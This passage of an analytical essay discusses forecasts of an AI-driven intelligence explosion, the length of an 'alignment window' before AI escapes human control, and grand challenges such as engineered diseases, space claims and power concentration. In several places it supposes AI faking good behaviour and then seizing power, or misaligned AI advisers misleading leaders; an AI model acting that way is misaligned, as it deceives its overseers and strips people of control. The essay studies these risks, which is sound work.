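Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time. Labour makes up about 70% of research spending, so MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a case in which thinking counts for 70% of research and the physical inputs don't grow. The required increase in thinking then rises from 620-fold to several thousand-fold. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase, and their conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand.

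But this version assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. If it can't, a shortage of laboratories would limit the pace, just as a shortage of chips might in AI research.

Some experiments also have to happen one after another, which limits how much extra effort can speed up progress. Following a suggestion from Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if every tenfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount to the pace of progress. Ten million times the effort then raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to about 20%. They concede that their case "no longer seems clear" on this assumption, particularly since it leaves out ideas getting harder to find. Growth would reach 20% only at the end of the decade and would average about seven times the recent rate, so the decade would bring about 70 years of progress rather than 100.

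They reply that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly even if particle physics and drug development stalled. This is a fair defence of the average, but it means that the problems that arrive depend on which fields advance, since a century's worth of progress in mathematics wouldn't produce an army of robots.

They also expect AI to get far more out of each experiment. It could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing one, reanalyse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. AI managers could direct people to run more experiments in parallel until robots could do the work. One precedent is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match what it did in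 one year, but they note that AlphaFold leaves out much of what drug developers need to know. Finding out how a new drug affects people over a year also still takes a year.

Regulation also adds delays. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to announce such meetings 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond that fixed delays would postpone the century of progress without cancelling it. They also expect countries to relax slow permitting rules once those rules become a serious economic and military handicap. But a delay of even a few years would push most new technology past the end of a seven-month alignment window.

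### Chips can take over where software stops

If AI can't keep accelerating through better software alone, it could still do so through better or more numerous chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops:

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for growth in effective compute |
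|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: AI improves AI software | About three months to train a new model, less for improvements after training | 50% | 50% | 12 OOMs |
| Chip technology: AI designs better chips | Months to adapt factories, then about a year to print as many chips as already exist | 65% | 75% | 6 OOMs |
| Chip production: AI and robots build more chips | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% | 5 OOMs on Earth, and 9 more with all the Sun's energy |

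These chances come from *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a self-described "rough research note", and don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war. The 50% chance for software is lower than the 60% in Forethought's later paper.

Returns to chip research have been about 5, much higher than those to software research. In the growth model on the slides by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, automating just over a fifth of chip research would therefore be enough for runaway growth, even if AI did no software research (5 × 0.2 = 1). But the model leaves out the time it takes to make the chips.

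Growth in chip production is simpler to explain. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in their design makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and factories devote three quarters of their output to building more factories. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, doubling about every two and a half years.

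All of these loops could speed up as AI shortened the delays. Davidson and colleagues suggest, as a theoretical limit, that effective compute might eventually double every day, about 100 times as fast as it has recently. As a comparison for chip production, they point out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, in about a day. This shows that nature can build computing machinery quickly, but it is weak evidence of how soon people or robots could.

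A failed software feedback loop could delay an intelligence explosion by years without preventing it. In the "gradual" scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only after AI has improved and expanded the chip industry. In the "bumpy" scenario, software first improves rapidly by three orders of magnitude, then stalls until better chips arrive.

That stall would come near the point where a cautious planner would end the alignment window. If progress stalled just before AI could escape control, people would have years to do research with extremely capable AI, but a slightly later stall would leave them living for years with AI they couldn't control.

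### How much would fall inside the window?

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson distinguishes *capability takeoff*, how quickly AI's abilities improve, from *impact takeoff*, how quickly AI changes the world. Regulation and safety concerns could keep capable AI out of the economy for decades. But impact takeoff could be faster than capability takeoff if people adopt advanced AI more readily than weaker AI. In his most extreme example, regulation prevents almost all economic effects until misaligned AI suddenly takes over.

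Physical capital can also limit AI's economic impact. In Davidson's model, unlimited AI labour would raise the world's output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of buildings and machines stayed the same. He warns that economic signs may appear long after AI has gained dangerous capabilities, so an ordinary-looking economy is weak evidence that AI is still controllable.

For a rough sense of scale, suppose technology advances at ten times its recent pace from the day ASARA arrives. Forethought's median estimate is that three years of AI progress would take seven months. A window that long would contain about six years of technological progress at the recent pace. If the returns to software research are 0.7, the window would last 4.5 years and contain 45 years of progress.

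If new technology takes three years to get from discovery into use, none would come into use during the short window, and 15 years' worth would during the long one. Even 15 years may be an overestimate, because ASARA automates only AI research, while MacAskill and Moorhouse start counting when AI matches human researchers in all fields.

A fast software explosion would therefore end the period of useful, controllable AI before the world had changed much, while a slow one would leave people trying to solve alignment during an industrial revolution.

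### Which problems can wait for aligned AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a *grand challenge* if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference between human extinction and an ideal civilisation. A grand challenge can wait for aligned superintelligence unless it arrives too early or the best opportunity to deal with it passes too early. They don't sort every challenge this way, so some entries in the last column below are based on applying their reasoning to the rest.

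| Grand challenge | Example | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI fakes good behaviour, then seizes power | No, since this is the alignment problem |
| Destructive technology | Engineered diseases, swarms of insect-sized drones, much larger nuclear arsenals | Mostly no, though machines that build things atom by atom probably come late enough |
| Concentration of power | A leader replaces soldiers and officials with loyal AI | No |
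| Lock-in of values | A regime keeps copying AI that never stops supporting it | Partly; technology that reshapes people's preferences probably comes late |
| AI agents and digital minds | Legal rights for AI that may be conscious | Partly, but early laws could set lasting precedents |
| Space | Claims to asteroids and other stars | The final division can, but interim rules can't |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that skip safety checks grow faster | Mostly no |
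| Damage to public reasoning | Skilled AI persuasion for false claims | No |
| Abundance | Sharing enormous new wealth | Mostly, though deals to share it are easier to make early |
| Unknown challenges | Ideas and inventions nobody has thought of | Nobody can tell |

Concentration of power is a particular problem for the plan to automate alignment research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the risk of a human takeover to come before the risk of an AI takeover, because it would be easier for AI to seize power with help from people who already have some. Today's dictators need soldiers and officials, who can desert them, and that protection would be lost if AI that always follows orders took over their work.

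During the alignment window, AI is by definition still under human control, which is what someone planning a coup would want. Making AI more obedient wouldn't help, because developers would still have to decide whose orders it should refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI that is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and then receives a presidential order that may be unconstitutional.

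### An engineered disease and a claim to the stars

The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's population. An engineered disease could spread faster, resist treatment and kill nearly everyone it infected. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a single release could kill most people on Earth if nobody had prepared substantial defences. As technology improves, producing such a disease would take less money and expertise. The danger depends on what one group can do, so it could arrive well before AI transforms the economy.

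The defences include stocks of protective equipment, ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, and systems for detecting new diseases. AI could improve the designs quickly, but people would still have to manufacture and install them. As an invented example, suppose AI makes the weapon feasible in January 2029, aligned superintelligence arrives a year later, and building the defences takes two years. Building would have to start by January 2027 to finish in time. If people waited for aligned AI, they would be unprotected for three years, or for two if the AI halved the building time.

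The stakes in space are also enormous, but the main decision is much less urgent. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so the first country or company to build a large industry in space could dominate everyone else without a war. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, less than a minute of the Sun's output could power the launch of a one-kilogram probe towards each of the ten billion galaxies within reach. They think settled star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so the first claims could last indefinitely.

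Nobody has to decide soon how to divide up these galaxies, and aligned AI could help people think about it. But it is urgent to prevent anyone from settling the question alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a treaty that allows missions beyond the solar system only with broad international consent. Rules on resources within the solar system might take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. In 2025 they expected major new agreements on space by about 2027, and the last important one had lasted nearly 60 years with hardly any changes.

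Negotiating early also helps because nobody yet knows who will win. Each side may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one side has won, it has no such reason to share. But the winner would still have to keep its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very difficult. They hope a clear rule would at least make other countries more willing to intervene while they still could.

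Preparing for an engineered disease takes factories, money and years of work. Interim rules for space need mainly diplomats and lawyers, and would take almost nothing away from alignment research.

### Competition for chips and attention

Suppose a developer uses 20% of its research chips for alignment and 80% for capabilities, then has to move a tenth of all its research chips to vaccine work during an epidemic. If progress grows with a field's share of chips to the power of 0.8, as in the earlier comparison of slowdowns, taking those chips from alignment slows alignment research by 43%. Taking them from capabilities slows capabilities research by only 10% and makes the window about 11% longer. This second option would not harm alignment, but the developer would lose ground to its rivals.

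Political attention is harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Leaders dealing with an epidemic and an attempted coup would have little time to judge whether a new model is safe.

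Agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers, could save time. Governments could then act on existing plans instead of first arguing about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. That trigger would fall inside an alignment window that opens at 20% automation, so there would still be time to use the plans.

Solving one problem can make another worse. Merging the leading AI projects would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but would concentrate power. Giving AI legal rights might reduce its reasons to rebel but could also rule out some alignment methods and make a takeover easier.

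AI could ease some of this pressure. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. AI negotiators could exchange secrets, work out an agreement and then forget everything except the result. Such help might make it easier to negotiate a slowdown, as well as a treaty on weapons or space. MacAskill and Moorhouse think getting this help even a few months earlier could be enormously useful. But in 2025, British and American officials working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the best publicly available models.

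As with alignment research, people can safely rely on this help only where they can check it. Engineers can test an air filter that AI has designed, but a president can't easily test advice about whether a rival will keep a promise, and a misaligned adviser could do great harm in that role. People might also reject good advice, because exposure to persuasive AI could make them suspicious of every argument. A good record of each system's forecasts would help leaders decide which systems to trust, but they would have to start compiling it well before the crisis.
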